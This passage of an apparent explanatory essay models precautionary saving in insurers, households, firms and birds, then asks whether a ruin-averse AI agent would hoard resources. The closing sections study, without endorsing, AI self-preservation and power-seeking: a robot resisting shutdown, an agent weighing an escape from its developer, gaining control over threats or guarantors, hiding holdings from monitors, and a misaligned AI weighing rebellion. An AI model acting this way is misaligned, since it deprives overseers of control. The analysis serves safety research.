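| Guarantor with a 90% chance of being able to pay | 12.7 | 20, less any fee |

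An insurer whose only goal is to minimise its risk of ruin would still keep adding to its reserve under all of these arrangements. The substitutes matter to an agent that tolerates a small risk of ruin or has other uses for its money.

### Public support and household saving

For many households, the guarantor is the state. Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes proposed in 1995 that public support for people with low incomes and few assets could explain why many poorer American households save almost nothing. Gruber and Yelowitz (1999), in *Public Health Insurance and Private Savings*, describe the gap behind that proposal, reporting that among households headed by someone aged 35 to 44, the median ratio of wealth to income was ten times as high for college graduates as for people who had not finished high school.

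Support of this kind discourages saving in two ways. It keeps a household's consumption from falling below a minimum, so a bad year is less frightening. It also commonly excludes households with more than a small amount of savings, so a family that has saved for a bad year may have to spend those savings before it gets help.

The two-period log agent from earlier shows the difference. It has 100 today and will receive 50 or 150 tomorrow with equal probability, and without support it saves 11.2. Suppose the state raises any income below 60 to 60 and ignores savings. The agent then saves 6.6, partly because it faces less risk and partly because the support raises its average income. Now suppose the state counts savings too, and pays only what the agent still needs to consume 60. The first 10 it saves are worthless in the bad case, because each dollar saved reduces the support by a dollar. The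 agent does best to save nothing. A much richer agent would never qualify for support, so neither version would affect its saving.

Gruber and Yelowitz tested the idea on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Between 1984 and 1993, the programme opened to many more children and pregnant women, at different times in different states and with different age limits for children, so they could separate the effect of eligibility from other differences between families. They estimate that in 1993 Medicaid lowered the wealth of eligible households by 16.3 percent and raised their consumption by 4.2 percent. Each $1,000 of Medicaid entitlement lowered wealth by 4.4 percent in states that still had an asset test, compared with 1.8 percent in states without one.

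These households owned so little that the effect on the whole sample's wealth was only 1.3 percent. Gruber and Yelowitz also point out that means-tested support cannot easily explain why wealth is so uneven among families too well off to qualify for it.

Other evidence supports the first mechanism, the income floor, more clearly than the second. Gruber and Yelowitz cite two studies of programmes that had no asset test. One found that introducing insurance against workplace injuries reduced working households' savings by 25 percent. The other estimated that making unemployment insurance 50 percent more generous would reduce savings by 14 percent.

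Studies of asset tests disagree. Hurst and Ziliak (2004), in *Do Welfare Asset Limits Affect Household Saving?*, followed single mothers from 1994 to 2001, when welfare rules changed substantially, and found no effect on their saving. Han and Wu (2026), in *Income vs. Asset Tests in the Safety Net*, call the evidence mixed. They cite a study in which people in states with looser limits for food assistance were more likely to keep at least $500 in the bank, but which found no significant effect on total wealth. The federal limit for food assistance is now $3,000 for most households, and a family that could never save that much has no reason to change how much it saves when a state removes the limit.

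### Forgone goals and low returns

A reserve has to stay available, so the agent cannot spend it on anything else. Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026), in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, study a household that may face an emergency at any time and also wants to pay for something on a fixed date, such as a child's college education. It must pay for the emergency if it can, but it may forgo the other goal. The household maximises a weighted sum of its chances of paying for each.

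When the college bill arrives, the household compares the value of paying it with the resulting fall in its chance of covering an emergency. Suppose it has $100,000, college costs $60,000 and an emergency would cost $50,000. Paying for college would leave $40,000. In the simplest version of the model, the household could then cover the emergency only if a risky investment with an even chance of success went well. If it puts more than two-thirds of its weight on covering the emergency, it keeps the money and turns down a college place it can afford.

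Campbell and colleagues also find that a reserve is more expensive when the household keeps it separate from its other savings. In one example, a household with separate accounts for the two goals needs about $6,000 more to do as well as a household with $33,000 in a single account. The difference disappears at high wealth, where either household can afford both goals. Having to give up other goals therefore limits a rich agent's reserve only if the agent still has something else to spend money on. If its other goals have a fixed price, it may have plenty left over for a reserve.

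Safe and accessible money also tends to earn less than other investments. Suppose the insurer's reserve earns 1 percent a year in cash, while its owners could earn 5 percent elsewhere. Raising the reserve from 26.5 to 40.4 average claims then costs about 0.55 average claims a year, or about 11 in today's value if the cost continues forever. This lowers the chance of ruin by 0.9 percentage points, so it is justified only if avoiding ruin is worth more than about 1,200 average claims. The insurer's expected profit of 20 a year, valued the same way, is worth only 400. The next tenfold reduction in risk costs the same amount again, but is justified only if avoiding ruin is worth more than about 12,000.

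An agent that feared ruin enough would accept these costs, and one that cared only about avoiding ruin would ignore them. But danger that grows with the reserve matters even to an agent that only wants to survive.

### A reserve that attracts danger

Small birds build up fat by day and burn it overnight, and in winter a bird with too little may starve when snow or ice covers its food. Yet wintering birds usually carry less fat than they could. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, explains this as a trade-off. A heavier bird survives longer without food, but it has to spend more time feeding, often exposed to predators, and is probably worse at escaping them. In Lima's simulation, the amount of fat that gives a bird its best chance of surviving the winter increases when food shortages become more frequent or severe, and decreases when predators become more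 dangerous.

Adding a danger of this kind to the insurance model gives even a ruin minimiser a stopping point. In the following model, invented for illustration, the agent's total risk is

0.83e^(−u/6) + hu

The first term is the chance of running out, from the exponential example with a 20 percent margin. The second is the danger that the reserve attracts, which rises by h for each average claim held. The agent should add to the reserve until another unit increases the danger by as much as it reduces the chance of running out, which happens at a reserve of 6 ln(0.139/h).

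| Danger per unit (h) | Best reserve | Chance of running out | Danger from the reserve | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 43.4 | 0.06% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 29.6 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.01 | 15.8 | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Above about 0.14 | 0 | 83% | 0% | 83% |

When h is 0.01, the agent should stop accumulating at 15.8 average claims, even though it still has a 6 percent chance of running out. Whenever the best reserve is above 6, the agent is more likely to fail because its reserve attracted danger than because it ran out. Similarly, in models of wintering birds, predators kill many more birds than starvation does at the safest level of fat. Agents with reserves can therefore be attacked often without holding too much.

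The agent stops accumulating only if the danger keeps rising as the reserve grows. If the danger levelled off at 10 percent once the reserve reached 10, any further addition would reduce the total risk, and a ruin minimiser would again accumulate without end. A very large reserve might also reduce the danger if the agent could spend some of it on defence.

Changes in the number of sparrowhawks in Britain provided a test of the theory. Pesticides greatly reduced their numbers in the 1960s, and the hawks recovered after the authorities restricted those chemicals. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins report that great tits, which the hawks hunt, became lighter in each region at about the time the hawks returned. They found that individual tits had adjusted their own weight, so the change did not come from hawks catching the heavier ones. *Winter body mass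 and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* describes similar declines in winter fat among shorebirds, which researchers have also linked to the recovery of birds of prey.

A larger study suggests that hawks explain only a small part of the change. Furness and Robinson (2018), in *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*, analysed more than 900,000 measurements of three tit species taken between 1965 and 2017, and found that midwinter weight fell by about 0.1 percent a year. The tits were lighter when there were more hawks, but temperature had a much stronger association with weight. Furness and Robinson also found a decline over time that neither factor explained, and suggest that people putting out more food in gardens may have contributed. Milder winters and more reliable food reduce the shortages that fat protects against, so these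 birds seem to behave like savers who keep a modest buffer.

Birds can also respond to a risk of starvation without getting fatter. In *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, Broggi and Nilsson (2023) gave captive great tits less food at unpredictable times for almost a week. The birds' weight did not change, but they used about 7 percent less energy at rest, which made the same fat last longer, much as a company can protect itself by cutting expenses. Their weight also did not change in a separate treatment that frightened them with model predators, alarm calls and people chasing them. This does not fit the simple trade-off between starvation and predation, although Broggi and Nilsson suggest that reactions to different predators may have cancelled out.

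How an agent stores its reserve also affects how dangerous the reserve is to hold. According to *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?* (Brodin, 2000), species that store food outside their bodies can carry less fat. They can stay lean for most of the day and retrieve food late in the afternoon to get through the night. Similarly, a person who fears thieves can hide money or divide it between several places. If a reserve is dangerous because it is visible or concentrated, an agent may therefore store it differently instead of holding less.

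### When the danger is another agent

A company may be able to control a rival or supplier that threatens it, which a great tit cannot do with the hawks that hunt it. For example, a manufacturer that depends on one supplier could store a year's worth of parts in case deliveries stop, or it could buy the supplier and store almost none. The second strategy would look more modest to anyone who saw only the warehouse, even though it involves taking over another company.

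Suppose that a rival causes the danger in the invented model, and that controlling the rival would lower h from 0.01 to 0.001. The agent holds 15.8 average claims and has a total risk of 22 percent. It could spend up to 7.5 of them on gaining control without increasing that risk, which would leave it with 8.3 and power over its rival. Control could therefore replace part of the reserve at first, but the agent would then have a reason to rebuild its reserve to 29.6, because holding money would be safer.

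Guarantees can create a similar incentive. An agent with a reliable guarantor needs little money of its own, but its survival depends on the guarantor's decisions, so it has reason to influence them. This would also apply to an AI system that relied on a promise from its developer.

Fear of ruin can also discourage an agent from seeking control, because the attempt may fail. Suppose trying costs nothing but failure means ruin. With a reserve of 15.8 and h at 0.01, the agent would try to reduce h to 0.001 only if the chance of failure was below about 15 percent. With a reserve of 29.6 and h already at 0.001, it would accept at most a 3 percent chance of failure to remove the danger completely. Safer agents are therefore less willing to gamble on gaining control. But an agent that cared only about avoiding ruin and could take control at no risk would do so however small the remaining danger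 was.

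## What households, firms and insurers do

In the buffer-stock model, a household whose savings exceed its target spends more, and its savings fall. Economists can rarely check this directly, because they can observe a household's savings but not its target or its reasons for saving. Most studies therefore infer the motive from how saving changes with age or with income risk.

### Saving by age

In *Consumption Over the Life Cycle*, Gourinchas and Parker (2002) used data on about 40,000 American households from 1980 to 1993 to estimate how average income and spending change over a working life. They then simulated households with different preferences facing realistic income risks. Simulated spending matched actual spending most closely with a discount rate of 4.0 to 4.5 percent a year and relative risk aversion between 0.5 and 1.4.

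Until about the age of 40, these simulated households aim to hold about 1.2 times their normal yearly income, including the current year's income, so their reserve is only about ten weeks' pay. They keep it this small mainly because they expect to earn more later, not because they discount the future heavily. In their forties they start saving seriously for retirement, and those savings also protect them against bad years.

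Gourinchas and Parker estimate that 60 to 70 percent of household wealth outside pensions exists because of income risk. The share is so large partly because they compare actual wealth with what households would have without risk, when young households would borrow heavily against their future pay. By this measure, a household that has $10,000 in the bank but would owe $20,000 without risk has $30,000 of precautionary wealth, three times what it owns. For the average household, precautionary wealth peaks at 3.6 times income at age 42 and then slowly declines.

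Gourinchas and Parker fitted their model to spending but not to wealth, which weakens the study. Their simulated households retire with wealth of about nine times their yearly income, not counting pensions. Real households aged 55 to 64 had only 7.4 times their income in 1998, even with pensions and housing included. The model therefore seems to overstate how much people accumulate, and it may also overstate the precautionary part.

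### Cautious people in safe jobs

Other economists compare people whose incomes are risky with people whose incomes are safe. This comparison can mislead because people choose their jobs. Suppose a cautious person becomes a civil servant and keeps three months' pay in the bank, while a bolder one sells cars on commission and keeps the same amount. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that income risk has no effect on saving, although both might save more if their own jobs became less secure.

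Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005) found that cautious people sort themselves into low-risk jobs, and that studies which ignore this can underestimate how strongly people save against risk. They studied people from the former East Germany, who had chosen their occupations before reunification in 1990 changed how risky those occupations were. A cautious East German could not have picked a job for the security it would offer in a market economy, whereas a cautious West German could become a civil servant for that reason.

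They also found that this sorting significantly reduces total precautionary wealth, because the people most inclined to build a reserve avoid the need for one by taking safe jobs. Caution may leave these workers with smaller reserves, as it may for an insurer that limits its risk by selling smaller policies.

But reunification changed much more than income risk. Fuchs-Schündeln (2008) found that East Germans saved a larger share of their income than West Germans in the following years, and that the difference shrank over time. People building up to a target level of wealth would behave this way. But East Germans started with little wealth, and the older ones had few years left to save for retirement, so they had reasons to save more even without any risk. Her model matched East Germans' saving only when households also had a precautionary motive.

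### A direct test in Italy

The Bank of Italy has asked households how much they think they need in savings for unexpected events, such as illness or a loss of earnings. *A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving* (Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri, 2007) treats the answers from 2002 and 2004 as each household's savings target. It uses 5,911 responses from households headed by someone aged 20 to 50. The median target was €25,000, slightly more than a year's income, and most targets were between two months' and six years' income.

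Jappelli and colleagues tested the model by calculating how much more households spent for each euro their wealth rose relative to their target. In simulations of the buffer-stock model, households spent about 62 cents more. With income risks and growth rates typical of Italy, the figure was 46 cents, and it stayed above about 45 cents under all plausible assumptions. The real households spent only 1.2 cents more for each euro.

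Jappelli and colleagues found much the same result in every group that seemed likely to fit the model better: the young, the self-employed, business owners, households with one earner and people who said they would pay a lot to receive a prize sooner. The figure was no higher than 2.5 cents in any of them. Survey errors could hide the true effect only if they accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in measured wealth. The survey's data on income and wealth are far more reliable than that.

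Two other findings go against the model. Among households that took part in both years, those with more than €60,000 in combined wealth and income typically added about €6,500 to that total instead of drawing it down. The median Italian ratio of resources to normal income also rose from about 2 at age 20 to about 6 at age 50, when under the model it should have stayed roughly constant.

This is strong evidence against a model in which households save only as a precaution, but weaker evidence that Italians have no limit on their emergency savings. The Bank of Italy asked what people needed for emergencies, but their wealth also included money for a home, retirement and their children. A couple with €60,000 who want €25,000 for emergencies and the rest for a flat are not above their overall target and have no reason to spend more. Jappelli and colleagues conclude that young Italians are less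 impatient than the model assumes and care a great deal about such goals. They acknowledge that some people may have stated what they would like to have instead of what they were trying to save.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the share of wealth that people hold as a precaution range from almost nothing to well over half. Much of the disagreement comes from what economists count as wealth. In the Italian survey, the typical household's stated emergency need was 31 percent of its total wealth but 332 percent of its financial wealth, because most of its wealth was in property. Jappelli and colleagues report that in a similar American survey it was 8 percent of total wealth and 20 percent of financial wealth. A house is worth a lot but is hard to sell quickly, so counting it lowers the precautionary share even though the household's reserve is the same.

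Researchers also measure risk in different ways. Some ask people how uncertain they are about their future earnings, some use how much people's incomes varied in the past, and others use the typical risk in people's occupations. An expected fall in income, such as during planned parental leave, counts as risk under the second measure but gives the household no reason to hold a reserve once the leave is over.

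Business owners also distort the evidence, because their incomes are risky and they are much richer than average, so including them makes it look as if risk causes wealth. Erik Hurst and his colleagues found a strong relationship between income risk and wealth in the United States, but according to Jappelli and colleagues it almost disappeared when Hurst's team left out business owners. A restaurant owner, for example, may have most of her wealth in the restaurant. She bought it to run it, and it would lose value in the same bad year that her income fell, so it would be a poor reserve.

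The fortunes of the very rich are even harder to explain by precaution, so a very large fortune is poor evidence that its owner fears ruin. Someone who owns $1 billion and spends $1 million a year could lose all other income and keep spending at that rate for 1,000 years, even without earning interest. In the buffer-stock model, another dollar gives this person almost no extra protection. Many of the richest people also keep much of their money in a single company, which they would probably avoid if they mainly feared losing it. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), Christopher Carroll argued that the simplest explanation is that they value wealth for its own sake, or for the power and status it brings.

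### Companies' cash

Companies have built up larger reserves as their business has become riskier. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, found that the average American industrial company held 10.5 percent of its assets in cash and short-term investments in 1980 and 23.2 percent in 2006. By 2006, the average company could have paid off all its debts with its cash.

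Bates, Kahle and Stulz related each company's cash to its other characteristics to see which changes could account for the rise in cash holdings. One important change was that cash flows had become more volatile. Companies also spent more on research, which is hard to stop and restart when money runs short, and held less inventory that they could sell in an emergency. The economists found no consistent evidence that the increase came from managers holding on to money that shareholders would rather have received.

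Companies that hold more cash because they face more risk may have moved to a higher target, but the figures cannot show that they would have stopped there. The average for cash holdings also gives a small biotechnology company the same weight as a car manufacturer, so it can rise when many young, risky companies join the stock market, even if no existing company changes its policy.

### Why insurers hold more than the law requires

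Insurers have to calculate explicitly how much capital they need. Most European insurers use a standard formula to find the amount that meets Solvency II's one-year, 99.5 percent standard. The formula estimates a severe loss for each type of risk, such as a fall in share prices or a run of storms, and then combines these losses, allowing for how unlikely they are to happen all at once. An insurer can use its own model instead if its supervisor approves.

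Suppose an insurer's yearly gains and losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of €100 million. Its required capital is then about €258 million. If it held exactly this amount, it would have a 50 percent chance of being below the requirement a year later, in which case its supervisor would demand a plan to restore the missing capital. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the insurer needs about €490 million, or 190 percent of the requirement.

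European insurers as a group have generally held more than twice the required capital since the rules took effect in 2016. An insurer might hold this much capital simply to keep its supervisor from intervening. It may also want a good credit rating, or want to avoid raising capital just after a large loss, when investors will ask a high price for it. An insurer can have all of these reasons without wanting to accumulate capital indefinitely.

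The same ratio can provide very different levels of safety. With normally distributed losses, an insurer holding twice the requirement has a chance of about one in eight million of losing all its capital within a year. If its largest losses are heavy-tailed, with a tail index of 2, the chance is one in 800. A supervisor who knows only the ratio cannot tell whether an insurer holds too much capital.

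### A regulator's ceiling

In the District of Columbia, regulators and courts spent more than a decade considering whether one insurer's surplus was too large. Group Hospitalization and Medical Services, Inc. (GHMSI) is a non-profit health insurer that sells policies under the CareFirst name in Washington and parts of Maryland and Virginia. It has no shareholders to demand dividends. A local law that took effect in 2009 requires it to spend on public health "to the maximum feasible extent consistent with financial soundness and efficiency". The law also requires the city's insurance commissioner to review GHMSI's surplus at least every three years.

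American regulators compare a health insurer's surplus with a reference amount called the authorized control level, which depends on the insurer's size and risks. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals, in *DC Appleseed Center for Law and Justice, Inc. v. DC Department* (2019), explains the thresholds that matter for GHMSI. If its surplus falls below 375 percent of the control level, the association that owns the Blue Cross and Blue Shield names starts to monitor it. Below 200 percent, it must give the regulator a recovery plan and could lose the right to use those names. (These percentages are not comparable with the ratios under Solvency II.)

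At the end of 2008, GHMSI held a surplus of $687 million, or 845 percent of its control level. *Surplus Review and Determination Regarding Group Hospitalization and Medical Services, Inc*, a ruling by the city's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, lists experts' recommendations for how much it should hold. Actuaries working for DC Appleseed, an advocacy group that wanted the money spent on public health, recommended 400 to 525 percent, while GHMSI's own actuaries recommended 750 to 1,050 percent. The commissioner decided in 2010 that the surplus was not excessive, but the appeals court sent the case back in 2012 because she had not weighed the surplus against the insurer's duty to spend on public health.

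By then GHMSI's surplus had grown, and a new review examined its surplus at the end of 2011, which was $963.5 million, or 998 percent. The actuaries modelled how premiums, medical costs and investments might develop over the next three years. They calculated how much surplus GHMSI needed at the start to have a given chance of staying above 200 percent throughout. DC Appleseed wanted a chance of no more than 90 percent, and GHMSI wanted 98 percent. The commissioner chose 95 percent, which gave a ceiling of 721 percent, or about $696 million.

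| Who proposed it | For which surplus | Reserve, as a share of the control level |
|---|---|---|
| DC Appleseed's actuaries | 2008 | 400–525% |
| Maryland regulator's consultants | 2008 | 700–900% |
| GHMSI's actuaries | 2008 | 750–1,050% |
| DC Appleseed | 2011 | 615% |
| D.C. commissioner (final ruling) | 2011 | 721% |
| D.C. commissioner's consultants | 2011 | 958% |
| GHMSI's actuaries | 2014 onwards | 1,050–1,350% |

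The commissioner's order, attached to DC Appleseed's *Petition for Review*, shows that his consultants had recommended a target of 958 percent, well above the ceiling he set. Much of the difference between the proposals came from how safe each side thought the insurer should be. The commissioner reasoned that if GHMSI fell below 200 percent, it would alarm customers and might lose its brand, but would not become insolvent. He therefore concluded that requiring more than 95 percent certainty of staying above that level would keep money from public health and was not necessary for the insurer's soundness.

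The two sides also disagreed about how often GHMSI would fall below the threshold if it had a 90 percent chance of staying above it over three years. One of the commissioner's experts said about once every ten years, while DC Appleseed's expert said once every thirty. The second figure is right if each three-year period is independent and starts with the same relative surplus. On the same assumptions, with the commissioner's figure of 95 percent, GHMSI would fall below the threshold about once every sixty years.

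GHMSI's actuaries, by contrast, recommended a target of 1,200 percent in *Development of Appropriate Surplus Target and Optimal Surplus Target Range* (Doran, Harris and Dunlap 2014). At the 2011 control level, that would have been almost $1.2 billion. They argued that GHMSI cannot sell shares to replace lost capital. Federal health reform also made its claims harder to predict. The reform forced it to pay rebates to customers in any part of its business that earned too much, even if other parts lost money, so it would take longer to recover from a loss. If its profit margin on ordinary policies were 1.5 percent instead of the 3 percent they assumed, the target would rise to 1,300 percent, in line with the ruin model.

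The commissioner attributed 21 percent of the excess to business in the District, or about $56 million according to DISB's *Commissioner Determines CareFirst 2011 Surplus Is Excessive* (2014). GHMSI argued that it had already spent enough on public health. In 2016 another commissioner ordered it to pay customers about $50 million in rebates. Both GHMSI and DC Appleseed appealed.

In 2019 the court upheld the 95 percent standard and the choice of a single ceiling instead of a range. It held that choosing the level of safety is partly a policy judgement, which actuaries cannot settle alone. But it told the commissioner to answer DC Appleseed's objection that the model exaggerated possible losses on shares. If accepted, that objection could have lowered the ceiling. The court also found that he had not properly explained the 21 percent share, and required him to do more to coordinate with Maryland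 and Virginia.

The parties settled through DISB's *Final Consent Order* (2021). GHMSI paid $95 million into a fund for the health of the District's residents, and the commissioner withdrew the rebate order. The payment was larger than the rebates but only about a tenth of the 2011 surplus, and it came more than nine years after the date under review. Under the order, the method behind the 721 percent ceiling does not bind future commissioners.

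Congress made later reviews harder to enforce in 2015 by changing GHMSI's charter. No jurisdiction can now make GHMSI reduce its surplus for any year after 2011 unless the District, Maryland and Virginia all agree that the whole surplus is excessive and agree on what to do about it.

### Who sets the limit

GHMSI seems to have had a limit of its own before the city imposed one. At the end of each year from 2004 to 2008, its surplus was between 845 and 955 percent of the control level, although the law on excessive surpluses took effect only in 2009. Its surplus then grew by 40 percent in dollars between 2008 and 2011, but roughly half of that growth matched an increase in the size and riskiness of its business, which is how a modest buffer would behave. But the range its actuaries recommended rose so much that the bottom of the 2014 range was as high as the top of the 2008 range. A target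 that can be raised this easily may not stop an insurer from accumulating.

Competition did little to limit GHMSI's reserve. Its chief executive testified that CareFirst provided 76 percent of the District's commercial coverage for individuals under 65, so few rivals could win its customers by keeping smaller reserves and charging less. Doran and colleagues cited competition as a reason to hold more, because large national insurers could draw on capital from elsewhere. Similar insurers also held large reserves. Consumers Union's *How Much is Too Much* (2015) found that nine other non-profit or customer-owned Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers held more than $12 billion between them in 2014. Consumers Union's earlier review had found that such insurers' surpluses greatly exceeded the required levels.

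Households, companies and insurers can often name the reserve they want, but researchers have seldom seen them reach it and then stop. The young American households come closest, and their own wish to spend future pay early limits their saving. Among companies and insurers, the limit depends much more on whether somebody else can claim the money. Shareholders can ask for dividends, but GHMSI's customers had to rely on a regulator. Even the most cautious of these savers had other uses for their money, so their behaviour reveals little about an agent that wants only to avoid ruin.

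## The argument that a ruin-averse AI agent would hoard, premise by premise

An AI agent could be far more single-minded than any household or insurer. Its objective might be survival alone, or a goal that it can pursue only while it survives. The argument that such an agent would hoard has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Losing enough resources would end the agent's pursuit of its goal.
2. Its objective gives weight to avoiding that.
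3. Nobody else covers its losses.
4. It is patient, or has a long horizon.
5. Holding more is cheap and does not itself put the agent in danger.
6. So the agent accumulates with no modest limit.

The conclusion also requires, as it did for the insurer, that losses have no known maximum.

### Older versions of the argument

In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist, even though nobody designed it to fear being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) adds that an agent has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others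 from taking them first.

These are reasons to want more, but they don't settle how much more. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims: that resources may help an agent reach its goals, that the agent may pursue those resources, and that it may pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hoarding alone would not establish the third claim, since an agent could save forever without harming anyone.

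The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even a limited goal may not limit an agent's use of resources. An AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain it had made them all, so it might keep using resources to check. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises other uses Bostrom saw for extra resources, such as backups and protection, and notes exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to use few resources.

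The paperclip argument depends on the AI having no other goal that competes with a tiny gain in certainty. Suppose, for illustration, that each independent recount removes 99 percent of the remaining doubt. The AI's chance of being wrong is then 1 percent after one count, one in a million after three and one in ten billion after five. If it values only the probability of success, it never stops counting. But if each count uses up something it values as much as a one-in-a-million chance of success, it stops after three. Bostrom's AI has the first kind of objective, like the insurer that minimises its chance of ruin.

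Bostrom also considered an agent that only has to reach a set probability of success, say 95 percent. He warned that such an agent might still pick a wasteful plan, since any plan that reaches the threshold is good enough. Accepting some risk of failure therefore removes the agent's need to accumulate, but doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

Other early work emphasised how caution might discourage an AI from fighting for resources. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that an AI less likely to win a conflict with humanity has less motive to start one, because it has to compare conflict with what it could get by cooperating. He also suggested building systems whose demands for resources people could easily meet. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, he makes the broader claim that very different goals lead, with few exceptions,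 to risk aversion over resources.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of an AI that wants up to n copies of some genome. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough, and the AI prefers having that for certain to a 10 percent chance of the whole universe. If the universe is just large enough for n copies, it prefers the gamble. If n is far larger than that, the AI might risk everything on a tiny chance that strange physics gives access to vastly more resources. Even then it may be fairly risk-averse, because owning twice as much of the universe would not let it do twice as much useful physics. Salamon concludes that the drive for resources is general but weaker than one might expect.

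Bostrom's argument and Salamon's can both be right about the same agent. An AI that wants a thousand copies and receives enough resources to make them has little reason to fight for more. But if it has no other use for the leftover resources, it may put all of them into guarding and recounting the copies. A goal that takes few resources to satisfy makes the AI less willing to gamble, but does not by itself set a level at which it stops accumulating.

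### Whether ruin is final

In the ruin model, an insurer that empties its reserve is out of business for good. Whether an AI agent faces anything similar depends on what happens after it uses up its computing budget. If its developer restarts it with its memory intact, running out is more like a household's bad month than an insurer's failure. The agent may still keep a buffer to avoid interruptions. If it has preferences like those of the buffer-stock savers and is impatient enough, it will aim to keep that buffer at a target size.

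An agent's goal may succeed even if the agent does not survive. If another laboratory can finish the work, an AI that wants a disease cured loses little by running out of money and may need no reserve.

Copies can also make ruin less likely. Omohundro notes that losing any one copy matters less when many are running. If ten copies each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing this year, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that the developer withdraws the model and stops every copy, the total risk is about 1 percent, and an eleventh copy hardly reduces it. Insurers that pool their reserves have the same problem when one storm hits them all.

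An agent may also be ruined before its money runs out. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to change its own goals, for instance to promote a company's products. An agent that wanted to keep its present goals would regard this as ruin, so it would have to keep its wealth above a higher threshold. Its buffer would grow by roughly as much as the threshold rose, but would still be limited.

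### How much weight ruin gets

An agent can avoid ruin without disliking it for its own sake. The chess robot resists being switched off only because it would miss games, and De Finetti's insurer keeps a reserve only to protect its dividends. An agent whose objective has no separate penalty for ruin will therefore often keep a modest buffer, although it would keep none if it had nothing to gain from continuing.

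Even with a very large penalty for ruin, that insurer stopped adding to its reserves at some point, as long as the penalty was finite and the owners discounted the future. The argument for hoarding therefore needs more than an AI that strongly dislikes ruin. The AI must also be very patient, or be unwilling to accept even a tiny increase in the risk of ruin for anything else in its objective.

### Who covers the losses

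For many AI agents, the developer that runs them could act as a guarantor. If the developer always topped up an agent's budget, the agent would need no reserve. But the agent would have to believe that this support will continue, and Salamon notes that people might break their promise or society might become too unstable for them to keep it. She adds that an AI has more reason to trust small promises that people can keep quickly.

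A guarantee that the agent only half believes does little to reduce the reserve it needs. In the earlier insurance example, a guarantor with a 90 percent chance of paying cut the reserve from 26.5 times the average claim to 12.7 times. If the chance of payment is only 51 percent, the insurer still needs about 22.3 times the average claim. If it is 99 percent or more, the insurer needs almost nothing.

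An agent that only minimises ruin would keep accumulating even if its guarantor were 99.9 percent reliable. A developer could therefore reduce accumulation more by making the agent tolerate more risk than by slightly improving an already good guarantee.

### Patience and the length of the task

The argument for hoarding applies to agents that work indefinitely or care about what happens long after their task ends. An agent with one afternoon to repair a computer program should reserve only enough computing time to finish, because anything left over is worthless to it. Many present-day tasks are like this.

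Among agents with long horizons, those that discount the future heavily usually stop accumulating sooner. Omohundro's chess robot wants to win as many games as possible and values a win in a thousand years as much as one today, so it is a poor guide to an agent that wants results this week. Salamon considers an AI so focused on the next second that it never plans an escape, because planning would take longer than that. Such impatience would be hard to build in securely. The AI might tamper with the clock that measured its time. If it could not tamper with the measure, it might put its effort into trying to invent a time machine.

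Patience also affects whether an agent would gamble on becoming independent. Suppose an agent earns a constant amount each year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of its developer cutting it off for good. It can make one escape attempt, which would remove that danger if it succeeded and ruin the agent if it failed. An agent that discounts at 10 percent a year and values every dollar equally would accept at most about a 9 percent chance of failure. One that only wanted to minimise its chance of ever being ruined would accept any chance of failure short of certainty, because a constant yearly risk makes eventual ruin certain.

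### The cost and danger of holding more

Omohundro's own account includes a reason for a reserve to stop growing. He argues that a rational system divides its resources so that one more unit would be equally valuable in every part of the system. A chess robot with no backup power gains a lot from its first battery, but after the hundredth it probably gains more from a faster processor. The robot may keep a modest reserve and still want unlimited computing power, because it acquires most resources to use rather than to hold in reserve.

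This limit disappears if the reserve costs nothing and the agent has no other use for its resources. It also disappears if the agent values only survival, because a faster processor is then worth buying only if it helps the agent survive.

Even an agent that cares only about survival can have reason to stop saving if a larger reserve puts it in more danger, as extra fat does for a bird. Developers might create such a danger by shutting down agents that hold too much. Forethought instead expects people to shut down AIs that they see using resources suspiciously, which would make suspicious spending dangerous but leave an agent free to let its savings grow. For the threat of shutdown to limit reserves, developers would have to monitor what agents own as well as what they do, and agents would have to be unable to hide their holdings.

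### Training an AI to prefer small, sure payments

In June 2026 Forethought made the opposing case, that the right kind of caution would keep an AI from trying to seize power. Its proposal is for AIs that turn out misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Developers would pay such an AI for cooperating and, after some vetting, let it spend the money on whatever it wanted. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally and had a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half the universe to cooperate, while a sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept very little.

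Forethought recommends training AIs to approximate CARA utility over wealth, meaning what the AI owns plus the discounted value of its future payments. In its main example, the coefficient of risk aversion, α, is 0.01 per dollar, so the utility from wealth w is 1 − e^(−0.01w). The AI estimates a 50 percent chance that a rebellion would succeed and a 51 percent chance that people would pay what they promised if it cooperated. A failed rebellion and non-payment would both leave it with nothing.

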